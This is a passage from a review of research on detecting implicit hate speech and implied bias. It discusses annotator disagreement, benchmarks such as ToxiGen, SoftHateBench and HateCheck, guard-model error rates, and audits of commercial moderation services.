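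For about 14,000 statements they added a method called ALICE, which makes the text harder to classify. As GPT-3 builds a sentence, ALICE ranks the possible continuations by combining their probability under GPT-3 with a score from a toxicity classifier. After toxic examples it favours wording that the classifier scores as harmless, and after harmless examples it favours wording scored as toxic.

By the paper's count, 98% of the statements are implicit, but this only means they contain no swear words or slurs. A direct statement that a group is stupid would count as implicit if politely worded.

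People checked only a small part of the data. For the human-checked test set, three annotators rated each of 792 statements, with an alpha of 0.64. In a separate comparison, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated two statements from each of 125 prompts, one with ALICE and one without. Without ALICE, people agreed with 95% of the harmless labels and 68% of the toxic ones. With ALICE, they agreed with 40% of the toxic labels, partly because ALICE often made the statements milder as well as harder to detect. The comparison used only 62 toxic prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but most readers would probably not call a large share of ToxiGen's "toxic" statements toxic.

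The same human ratings can produce different labels, depending on how researchers combine them. Hartvigsen and colleagues took the higher of two scores on a five-point scale and called a 3 ambiguous. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) adds two scores and counts a statement as hate if the sum is above 5.5. A statement with two 3s is ambiguous under the first rule and hateful under the second.

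Synthetic text is useful for testing whether a classifier can tell harmful from harmless statements about the same group. Most annotators took about 90% of the checked statements for human writing. But synthetic text can't show how often people write such things or which stereotypes they use. A ToxiGen statement also has no speaker or surrounding conversation. Annotators can't ask what the speaker meant, as one could with the manager, so they can judge only what a reader would take from the words.

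### Who sees the bias

Most people agree about extreme statements. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed each of 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented posts. Among those who rated "Women should be killed", 83% of Americans and 87% of Germans found it very or extremely hateful. The figures for "Women are just different from men" were 2% and 5%. The hiring sentence is more pointed than the second statement, but surely much closer to it than to the first.

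Ambiguity also weakens people's reactions without removing them. In *Investigating Preservice Teachers' Competence to Notice Ethnic Microaggressions in the Classroom*, trainee teachers read short descriptions of school incidents and rated how strongly each came across as a microaggression. Among incidents about school performance, clear microaggressions averaged 5.87, ambiguous ones 4.57 and neutral incidents 2.08.

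*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on which annotators react to a statement, and why. The researchers asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured seven attitudes with questionnaires. Five of the posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were prejudiced against Black people but contained no slurs.

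Racist beliefs, measured with a standard scale that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, had the strongest association with the ratings. People who scored higher on it rated the five posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship). Statistically, these scores account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. People also rated the posts as more racist if they believed more strongly that hate speech does harm (0.53), and as less racist if they were more supportive of unrestricted offensive speech (−0.47) or more politically conservative (−0.44).

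Demographic differences were smaller. Women rated the posts about a third of a standard deviation more racist than men did. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

These correlations come from five hand-picked posts, and their cause is unclear. Someone who denies that racism is a problem may not notice what the remark about doctors implies, or may notice and see nothing wrong with it. A moderator would want to know which, because explaining the implied claim might help only if the person had missed it.

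In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower racism ratings, but the association was weak (a coefficient of −0.19), and conservatism was no longer significantly associated with those ratings. The researchers had cut each attitude scale to a single question and included posts with slurs, so the two studies' results are hard to compare directly. Conservatives did, however, give higher racism ratings to posts in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans.

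Sap and colleagues also mention that several hate speech datasets, including Social Bias Frames, used crowdworkers chosen for their liberal views. The alpha of 0.51 therefore comes from a relatively like-minded group, and a cross-section of the public would probably agree less.

Members of a group can judge statements about it differently from other people. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 ToxiGen statements about eight groups and used a language model to write conversations around many of them. They collected six ratings for each version, three from members of the group and three from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. With only three raters in each set, some of this disagreement would have happened by chance, but the ratings also differed significantly overall.

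When outsiders and members disagreed, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Members also disagreed with one another. Across all raters, alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, warns that a simple split between members and outsiders hides such disagreements within a community.

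Adding a comment before and after the statement also changed the judgments. Posts about Muslims, women and Black people more often went from being judged harmless to toxic, while posts about the other groups more often went from toxic to harmless. The added context brought the judgments of group members and outsiders closer together on posts about Black and Asian people and further apart on the rest. A language model wrote these conversations, so real threads might have different effects.

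Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for general patterns in four English datasets of harmful language. Their statistical model accounted for some annotators being stricter than others overall. With this adjustment, no annotator characteristic, such as age or gender, had a clear effect by itself in the two datasets they analysed in full. Combinations mattered more. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. In another, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. Maurer and colleagues say this raises the question of how different age groups perceive hate that contains no such words.

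They also split the annotators of a third dataset into two similar halves that had rated the same texts. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A pattern found in one set of annotators is therefore weak evidence that another set will show it, even with the same instructions.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) link disagreement to gender and ethnicity in most of the datasets they examined. This need not contradict the previous point, because they measured polarisation, meaning ratings that cluster around separate points on the scale. Suppose women find one post much worse than men do, and men find another much worse than women do. The average ratings for men and women could be identical even though gender divides opinion on both posts. The formula for their measure contradicts their explanation of its positive and negative values, so it is hard to tell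 the direction of each group's effect.

In the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, which include the ratings from *Annotators with Attitudes*, some comments stayed polarised however Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos grouped the annotators. They estimate that up to 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis, nearly seven times as many as in Social Bias Frames. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators were also inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

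### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Whether such disagreement is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes **descriptive** annotation, in which people give their own views, as in a survey, from **prescriptive** annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

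To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.20. The second group got detailed guidelines and decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. Their agreement was 94% and their kappa 0.78. The third group got the same question as the second but only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15, apparently because the short definition left them relying on their own opinions.

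The 0.78 may be too high for implied bias. The tweets came from a corpus gathered by searching for hateful terms, and *ToxiGen* reports that only 30% of that corpus is free of profanity and slurs. A guideline can settle how to treat a particular slur. It could also tell annotators to flag any remark that implies a group is less competent, but they would still have to decide whether the hiring sentence implies that.

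A descriptive dataset needs many annotators from a clearly chosen population, and a majority vote discards the minority views the dataset was meant to record. Disagreement may also reflect mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from differences of opinion. A prescriptive dataset suits a company that has to enforce one policy, and anyone can read the guidelines and object to them. But whoever writes the guidelines decides whose view counts, and no guideline covers every case. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they used for each label, so that others can trace a disputed label to a specific rule.

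According to Röttger and colleagues, most datasets follow neither approach properly, and this seems true of Social Bias Frames and the first stage of *Latent Hatred*. The Social Bias Frames question about offence to "anyone" is neither a personal opinion nor a detailed rule. The crowdworkers who labelled the tweets for *Latent Hatred* had a definition and some examples, so their instructions were closer to those of Röttger's third group than to those of the second.

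### What a correct label can mean

A label for implied bias can be correct as a report of what a given population thinks or as an application of a given rule. If most people surveyed see nothing wrong with the hiring sentence, "harmless" correctly reports their view, but it is the wrong label if the platform prohibits implied claims of inferiority.

With small panels, the label also depends on who happens to be chosen. Suppose 60% of a population would call the sentence offensive. A majority vote among three randomly chosen people would still label it harmless about 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352). A classifier that matched the population's majority opinion would then be marked wrong because of an error in the test set.

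ToxiGen shows how large the effect can be. If a classifier flagged exactly the statements that people judge toxic, scoring it against the prompt labels would make it appear to miss about 32% of the statements labeled toxic that were written without ALICE, because people rejected that share of the labels. Another classifier that had learned to reproduce the prompt labels could score better while agreeing less with people.

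*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests a new model on real posts from HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset. The model disagreed with 597 of 1,922 labels, for a measured accuracy of 69%. Two researchers reviewed those disagreements and considered the label problematic in 335 of them. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. If the model was right in all 335 cases, its accuracy would be 86%.

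That is a generous upper limit, since a doubtful label does not make the model's answer right. The researchers also reviewed only the cases where the model and the label differed. If the annotators and the model had both passed a post like the hiring sentence, the model's answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have reviewed it.

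## Benchmark tests of how often classifiers miss implied bias, and why

In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues tested how well classifiers could tell implicit hate from harmless tweets, using tweets they had collected from hate groups. Perspective API, which had no training on these tweets, reached an F1 of 0.55. Systems that worked from word counts reached up to 0.64 after training on part of the collection. The best result, 0.70, came from a version of BERT trained on the same tweets plus extra examples made by machine-translating tweets into another language and back. It caught 73% of the implicit hate, but about a third of the tweets it flagged were harmless.

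### What the missed tweets had in common

The researchers then read 100 tweets that this model had missed and sorted them by what made them difficult.

| Difficulty | Share of misses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the writer frames a person or group | 25% | A headline reading "three Muslims convicted" |
| An implied link between two clauses | 19% | "I like him and he's white" |
| Colloquial or idiomatic phrasing | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
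| Coded symbols | 15% | #WPWW, for "white pride world wide" |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| Common sense about social relations | 11% | "POC need us and not the other way around" |
| Metaphor | 7% | "a mongrel future" |

The shares total 109%, so some tweets were difficult in more than one way. In "I like him and he's white", the reader has to notice that the writer offers the man's race as a reason for liking him. The hiring sentence would need a similar step, because the speaker never says how hiring more women relates to lower standards.

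The causes in this list are the researchers' own interpretation of the missed tweets, and many of the tweets that the model caught may have been just as ironic or idiomatic. In the full test, the model missed 9% of the tweets in the irony category, compared with 36% for incitement, 30% for white grievance and 23% for stereotypes. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers had enlarged the three categories with the fewest misses (irony, inferiority and threats), partly with tweets that a classifier had found. ElSherief and colleagues warn that such tweets may be easier to classify.

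ElSherief and colleagues also tested whether background knowledge would help the model, by adding information from two databases. Wikidata holds facts about people, places and organisations, and ConceptNet links everyday words to related ideas. F1 fell slightly, from 0.704 to 0.699 with Wikidata and 0.693 with ConceptNet. This was a fairly weak test, since only about half the tweets matched a Wikidata entry. But facts about women or job interviews would not explain why a manager had brought up standards. They suggest that detection may need more reasoning about how the things mentioned in a tweet are related.

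### An argument without its conclusion

Su and colleagues built SoftHateBench to test classifiers on that kind of reasoning. Their argument model, taken from argumentation theory, divides the comment about the asylum hostel into five parts.

| Part of the argument | Stated? | In the hostel comment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Yes | Every town has a right to feel safe. |
| Claim about the group | Yes | Since the hostel opened, people have started locking their doors. |
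| Premise | No | Asylum seekers make the town unsafe. |
| Rule | No | If something makes a town unsafe, the town should get rid of it. |
| Hostile conclusion | No | The asylum seekers should go. |

The reader combines the shared belief with the claim to reach the premise, then applies the rule to that premise to reach the conclusion. The rule follows a pattern, from harm to sanction, that people also use in harmless arguments about noisy bars or dangerous dogs.

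Both steps seem reasonable, but new information can overturn them. For example, the neighbours may be locking their doors because of a newspaper story. Even if there were a real problem near the hostel, better street lighting might solve it. This gives the writer the same deniability as the manager.

The researchers built the benchmark from hateful posts in six public datasets, including *Latent Hatred*. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, identified the hostile conclusion of each post and then worked backwards to a shared belief and a claim that could lead a reader to it. Software ranked the results by estimating how well each step supported the next and how much effort a reader would need to follow it. The final set has 4,745 arguments about 28 groups. Each argument also has two versions that are more veiled, one less direct about which group it means and the other less direct about both the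 group and the hostility.

### How much the systems caught

Su and colleagues ran twelve systems on the original posts and on all three versions of the arguments. The table gives the average percentage that each type of system flagged as hateful.

| Type of system | Original posts | Plain arguments | Group veiled | Group and hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
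| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 mini | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Smaller general language models (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Guard models (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. On the most veiled arguments, GPT-5 mini had the highest rate, flagging 49.8%, while the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.6%. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard-4B, flagged 27.7% of the plain arguments but 70.8% of those that were vaguer about the group. The paper attributes the higher rate to greater sensitivity to coded references, but it doesn't test this explanation.

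The way the researchers selected texts probably exaggerates the drop in detection rates from the original posts to the arguments. They kept an original post only if at least eight of eleven automatic detectors flagged it, and six of those detectors appear to be among the twelve systems they later tested. They also used two older encoder classifiers to filter out generated arguments that looked openly hateful, so the remaining arguments were ones that similar software had already passed. This puts the encoder classifiers at a particular disadvantage. However, GPT-5 mini played no part in either selection, and its detection rate still fell from 91.6% to 70.4% on the plain arguments and to about 50% on both veiled versions.

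Some of the arguments may not be hateful. Three trained annotators checked 500 sets of three versions of an argument and decided whether a reader could infer a hostile position from each text. By majority vote, a reader could do so for 85% of the plain arguments, 76% of those with a veiled group and only 64% of the most veiled. The annotators could identify the target group in 68% of the most veiled texts. A classifier that agreed perfectly with them would therefore score about 64% on the most veiled version, and GPT-5 mini's 49.8% is not far below that. But the average of 21.2% is much too low for doubtful items to explain most of the misses.

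The arguments at least resemble real posts. When the annotators saw 155 generated texts mixed with 155 real examples of soft hate from Twitter, they told the two apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A more serious limitation is that the main test contains no harmless texts, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. This makes some of the differences between models hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B, which usually reasons in writing before it answers, flagged 48.9% of the plain arguments, while Gemma 3, with a fifth as many parameters, flagged 73.5%. Su and colleagues conclude that general reasoning ability is not enough for this task, but Gemma 3 may just be more likely to flag any text, harmless or not.

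An appendix partly fills the gap for three models. The researchers had DeepSeek write opposites of 500 hostile conclusions (for instance, that a group should be welcomed instead of restricted), then generated arguments for those opposites in the same way. On the mixed set, accuracy was 72.6% for GPT-5 mini, 62.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 55.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. The same models scored 76% to 81% on *Latent Hatred*.

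The appendix gives no false-alarm rates, but if half of the texts were hateful and came from the most veiled version, the published accuracy and F1 figures fit rates of about 5% for GPT-5 mini and below 1% for the other two models. This suggests that the three models missed hostile arguments because they flagged very little. But a text arguing that a group should be welcomed is easy to recognize as harmless. A harder test would be a text by a resident who asks for street lighting near the hostel but doesn't want anyone to leave.

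### Supplying the missing premise

A model might pass the hostel comment because it does not classify the idea that asylum seekers are dangerous as hateful, or because it fails to infer that idea from the two stated sentences. To find out which, Su and colleagues gave three small language models the stated sentences alone, then with the premise added, then with both the premise and the rule. Detection improved for every model on every version. On the most veiled arguments, Qwen3-4B's detection rose from 23.0% to 92.4% with the premise and to 94.2% with both. The researchers conclude that the models fail mainly because they do not make the inference.

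But the premise itself states much of the bias that the model is supposed to infer. With the hostel comment, the input would now include "Asylum seekers make the town unsafe", which is close to open prejudice. The model could flag that sentence without connecting it to the other two. The experiment did not test the premise alone, or a hostile premise paired with an unrelated harmless text. If Qwen3 flagged the premise alone 92% of the time, the gain would not be evidence of better inference.

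The result makes it unlikely that Qwen3 finds such claims acceptable, since it nearly always flags them once they are stated. It leaves open whether the model fails to infer the premise, or infers it but doesn't count it when labeling the text. The instructions may matter, since the models were told to answer "hateful" if the text contained threats, slurs, derogatory content or support for excluding a group, with no mention of implications. A model could reasonably have taken that to mean stated content only.

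The experiment also used premises from the benchmark, which started from a hostile conclusion each time. A working moderation system would have to generate its own premises, including for harmless texts such as the hiring sentence when the female engineer says it, where a hostile premise would be wrong.

### Misses and false alarms on the same statements

Safety-Flag, Hu's collection of seven safety tests, measures both kinds of error. One test consists of 200 statements from ToxiGen, half toxic and half harmless. Hu left out statements with middling scores and took the labels from people's ratings instead of the prompts given to GPT-3, which avoids ToxiGen's worst labelling problems. The table shows how six general language models did.

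| Model | Toxic statements missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 72% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 61% |

OLMo and Llama are similar in size but made opposite errors. OLMo failed to flag the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which openly calls for exclusion but contains no slur. Llama caught 99 of the 100 toxic statements only because it flagged almost everything, so it would have looked excellent on a test without harmless statements. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest combined error. With only 100 statements of each kind, a gap of a few percentage points means little. Miss rates would probably also be higher for milder remarks like the hiring sentence, because people had rated the toxic statements in this test 4 or 5 out of 5.

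A model's error rates also depend on how the question is asked. The models had to choose between option A (flag the text) and option B (leave it). Hu swapped the letters in three of the other tests. In one, about everyday moral judgments, the swap cut OLMo's miss rate from 80% to 2% but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. A published miss rate therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and may be quite different for the same model in another company's software.

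Safety-Flag reports guard models' results only as averages over six tests, most of which concern other harms, such as dangerous requests to a chatbot. On average, ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%, and each wrongly flagged less than 5% of harmless items. WildGuard missed 11% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless ones, although its training data overlap with one of the tests.

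*HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) tested two smaller guard models on implicit hate. It reports **macro-F1**, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. The smallest Llama Guard 3 scored 0.53 on *Latent Hatred* and 0.52 on Social Bias Frames, while BLOOMZ-Guardrail scored 0.49 and 0.44. BLOOMZ-Guardrail's accuracy on *Latent Hatred* was 66%, but a system that called every post harmless would have got about 65%.

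A guard model turns each post into a list of numbers. The researchers then averaged these lists across 500 hateful posts to get a "prototype" of hateful text, and did the same for harmless posts. They gave each new post the label of the prototype it resembled more. This raised Llama Guard's macro-F1 to 0.62 on *Latent Hatred* and 0.70 on Social Bias Frames without changing the model itself. In tests on other models, 50 examples of each kind worked almost as well as 500.

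The guard model's internal numbers therefore contained information about implicit hate that its usual verdicts did not reflect. But part of the gain probably comes from learning how each dataset defines hate, because Llama Guard's normal verdict follows Meta's list of hazards, whereas the prototypes came from posts that the dataset's own annotators had labelled. The score of 0.62 is also well below the 0.74 that BERT reached after training on *Latent Hatred*.

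Guard models may also look better on artificial examples than on real posts. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service averaged a macro-F1 of 0.92 on hate speech tests written by a language model. On human-labelled posts from ten datasets, they scored 0.74 and 0.77. Llama Guard passed one post that reads "I just saw a woman masterfully parallel park thats a first for me". The writer praises one driver but implies that women in general park badly, which a reader can infer in much the same way as with the hiring sentence.

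The drop from 0.92 may have more to do with the labels than with implied bias. The collection includes many posts with slurs and open insults, and some of its labels are doubtful. For example, "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" is labeled unsafe, though few moderators would delete it. Machlovi and colleagues count Llama Guard's "safe" classification of this post as an error.

### Do classifiers go by the words?

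The usual explanation for all these misses is that classifiers learn which words tend to appear in toxic text and give too little weight to what a sentence means. The training data encourage this, because a model can do well on some datasets by learning the swear words. ElSherief and colleagues found swear words in about 70% of the hateful posts in one widely used Twitter dataset and 74% in another. The figure is 3% in *Latent Hatred*, from which they had removed tweets with known offensive words.

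*UNMASK* (2026) provides direct evidence of such shortcuts in BERT and a closely related model, RoBERTa. It identifies word patterns that the two models use to score online comments for toxicity, then tests how much each pattern affects the scores. Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, at 67 points for BERT and 66 for RoBERTa. Terms for sexual orientation had effects of 49 and 48 points, although naming a group is not toxic in itself.

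If classifiers rely on certain words, they should miss hate that lacks those words and flag harmless text that contains them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested both predictions on HateCheck, a set of short hand-written test cases, and its versions in ten other languages. They compared demeaning statements that contain no slurs, swear words or explicit insults with harmless texts that look hateful, such as counter-speech (replies that challenge hate, often by quoting it). Their English results follow.

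| System | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Encoder classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6% | 26.2% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7% | 60.7% |

The word list caught some implicit hate, but largely because it contains words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms. The encoder classifier did little better, with an AUC of 0.52, barely above chance. Lowering its threshold would catch more hate, but it would also flag harmless texts at nearly the same rate as hateful ones. The explanation that classifiers rely on particular words fits older classifiers very well.

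The larger guard models clearly use more than surface form, with an AUC of 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 0.87 for PolyGuard. Sabadin and colleagues still conclude that all five systems decide largely on surface form, because individual human annotators reached 0.99 on a comparable measure for the English cases. That conclusion seems too strong, because a guard model can fall short of people for other reasons. These models were built to check requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, which might treat quoted hate as a problem whoever quotes it. The researchers also have links to a moderation company that builds the kind of behaviour-based systems they favour, and the paper does not test one.

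The premise experiment is also hard to reconcile with a purely word-based explanation. "Asylum seekers make the town unsafe" contains no offensive word, yet Qwen3-4B flagged nearly all the arguments that came with a premise of this kind. Its detection seems to depend on a stated claim about a group. This may also be why Qwen3Guard does much better on HateCheck, where the implicit hate consists of brief derogatory statements, than on SoftHateBench, where the claim is missing. The two tests used models of different sizes from the same family, so the comparison is only rough.

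Results from Proskurina and colleagues suggest that offensive words in the training data are not the whole problem, because training on implicit hate does not always solve it. BERT scored a macro-F1 of 0.74 on *Latent Hatred* after training on tweets from that collection, but only 0.54 after training on Social Bias Frames, which also contains implied bias. That was slightly worse than its scores after training on either of two datasets of mostly explicit hate (0.58 and 0.56). Learning the implications behind mean jokes on Reddit apparently does not enable a model to recognise those in tweets from hate groups.

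Proskurina and colleagues also tested how many layers of processing a model needs. They let BERT, which has 12 layers, stop as soon as a text was clearly closer to one prototype than the other. Their averages only partly support their conclusion that implicit hate needs deeper processing than explicit hate. BERT stopped after about 10.5 layers on both implicit datasets, compared with 9.8 on one explicit dataset and 10.7 on the other. With a second model, OPT, the tweets from *Latent Hatred* needed the fewest layers of all.

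### Newer models and ordinary traffic

Most of the models in these tests are small, and several have newer versions. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the more recent models, missed 19% of harmful items in Safety-Flag and flagged 10% of harmless ones. Those are averages over all seven tests, so they don't show how it did on implied bias. The guard models in the HateCheck comparison, both from 2025, missed very little implicit hate in English but sometimes missed much more in other languages. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, while PolyGuard missed 16% and 40%.

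Benchmarks also contain far more hate than a real platform does. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. That is about a seventh of the 2% in the earlier example of 10,000 posts, so false alarms would outnumber correct flags by even more than in that example.

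The researchers tested GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, on these tweets without giving it any examples. It caught much of the hate, but with very low precision. Perspective and the other older classifiers also failed to combine high recall with high precision at any threshold. Many of their false alarms were rude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group, which again suggests that these classifiers react to offensive words.

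The older classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%, so human moderators who started with the highest scores would find many of them quickly. But Tonneau and colleagues did not separate implied hate from open abuse. If the older classifiers rank by offensive words, a tweet like the hiring sentence would probably score below the top 3.2%, and moderators might never review it.

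## Audits of commercial moderation services

Researchers can run most of the models in those benchmark tests on their own machines, but neither they nor customers such as newspapers can look inside a commercial service. Hartmann and colleagues designed the audit in *Lost in Moderation* to work without that access. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API.

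They drew the texts from four datasets and balanced each one between hateful and harmless items. For implied bias, they used ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames, although Social Bias Frames also contains plenty of open abuse. For explicit hate, they used Civil Comments (long reader comments, published by Jigsaw) and HateXplain (short posts). They kept only the ToxiGen statements on which the human annotators agreed, which avoids most of that dataset's unreliable labels.

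The services score different categories. Perspective has one for identity attacks, for example, while Amazon has one for hate speech and another for insults. For each service and dataset, the researchers chose the categories that best matched the dataset's labels and used the highest score among them.

### Misses and false alarms

The table gives the percentage of hateful texts that each service missed and the percentage of harmless texts that it flagged.

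| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: flagged | Social Bias Frames: missed | Social Bias Frames: flagged | Civil Comments: missed | Civil Comments: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9 | 7.2 | 25.1 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Google | 35.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 | 50.3 | 1.8 | 58.4 |
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| OpenAI | 33.2 (doubtful) | 5.6 | 53.4 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
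| Perspective | 75.4 | 1.2 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 3.3 |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Perspective all missed far more toxic text on ToxiGen than on Civil Comments. Perspective had the widest gap, but Civil Comments gives it an advantage because Jigsaw produced both the dataset and the service. Jigsaw's documentation reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. In the audit, its AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, but only 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on Social Bias Frames and 0.70 on HateXplain.

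OpenAI's published ToxiGen figures are inconsistent. When half the texts are hateful, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the false positive and false negative rates. This formula matches the published ToxiGen accuracy of the other four services almost exactly, but for OpenAI it gives 80.6%, while the published figure is 70.3%. The published F1 score fits the lower accuracy, and together they would imply a false negative rate of about 54%. OpenAI's apparent lead on ToxiGen may therefore be due to a misprint.

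### Where the line falls

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements at the audit's threshold of 0.5, but its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly well. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, so an operator could lower the threshold considerably before false alarms became common on this test. A news site that used Coral's old default threshold of 0.8 would have missed even more of the hateful statements.

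Perspective failed on ToxiGen partly because its threshold was too high and partly because the model scored the harmless statement above the hateful one in about one in six pairs. A lower threshold would help less on Social Bias Frames, where Perspective missed 55% of the offensive posts while already flagging 22% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would help Google's service very little, since its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.65.

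Hartmann and colleagues found real guidance for operators on choosing a threshold only in Perspective's documentation. OpenAI mentioned that thresholds need care, and Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

### Which groups the services served badly

The researchers also calculated an AUC for each of eight groups. Half the texts in each calculation were about the group and half came at random from the whole dataset, so the comparison was similar for every group. Averaged over the five services, texts about LGBTQIA+ people had the lowest AUC on both ToxiGen (0.67) and Civil Comments (0.73). Texts about women had 0.81 and 0.80. On HateXplain, however, where the hate is more explicit, texts about LGBTQIA+ people had the highest average AUC of the six groups tested (0.86).

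Error rates show whether a service tends to flag harmless texts about a group or miss hate against it, which an AUC doesn't show. The services most often flagged harmless texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They most often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service also missed much of the hate against Asian and Latino people. LGBTQIA+ people were affected by both kinds of error, because the services also missed coded attacks on them.

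Google's service produced the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements.

These comparisons assume that the labels are equally reliable and the texts equally difficult for every group, and neither assumption is certain. If the hateful statements about disabled people are subtler than those about women, a service will miss more of them even if it treats both groups the same. Some samples were also small, such as the 202 ToxiGen statements about women.

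### Swapping one word

The second method avoids the problem of unequal texts by changing only the group named. The researchers took a sentence such as "Being gay is great", replaced "gay" with "straight", and compared the two scores. They did this for 34 words, using 25,738 pairs built from short templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. For each pair, they subtracted the minority version's score from the majority version's. A result of −0.24 means the sentence scored 0.24 higher when it named the minority.

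That was the average for "gay". For "LGBTQ+" it was only −0.05, so the scores seem to depend more on the particular word than on the group. A harmless sentence that would score 0.30 with "straight" could score above the 0.5 threshold with "gay". LGBTQIA+ terms raised the score at every service. Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's had the smallest differences overall. Latino terms usually scored slightly lower than "white", which fits the high miss rates for that group.

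Training data probably explain much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the minority words carried a hate label.

The method works only if swapping the group leaves the rest of the meaning unchanged. In one HateXplain post, "the muslim world is ripping the christians" becomes a complaint about the Christian world ripping the Christians. Implied bias is a more serious problem because the swap can remove the stereotype. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more men" does not suggest that men are less qualified, because no familiar stereotype supports that inference. A good classifier should therefore give it a lower toxicity score than the original hiring sentence. The swap can show whether a service unfairly penalises a word in a neutral sentence, but it can't test whether the service recognises an implied stereotype.

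### How much each word adds

For the third method, the researchers used SHAP, which divides a text's score among its words using a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The software blanks out different combinations of words, records how the score changes, and averages each word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added.

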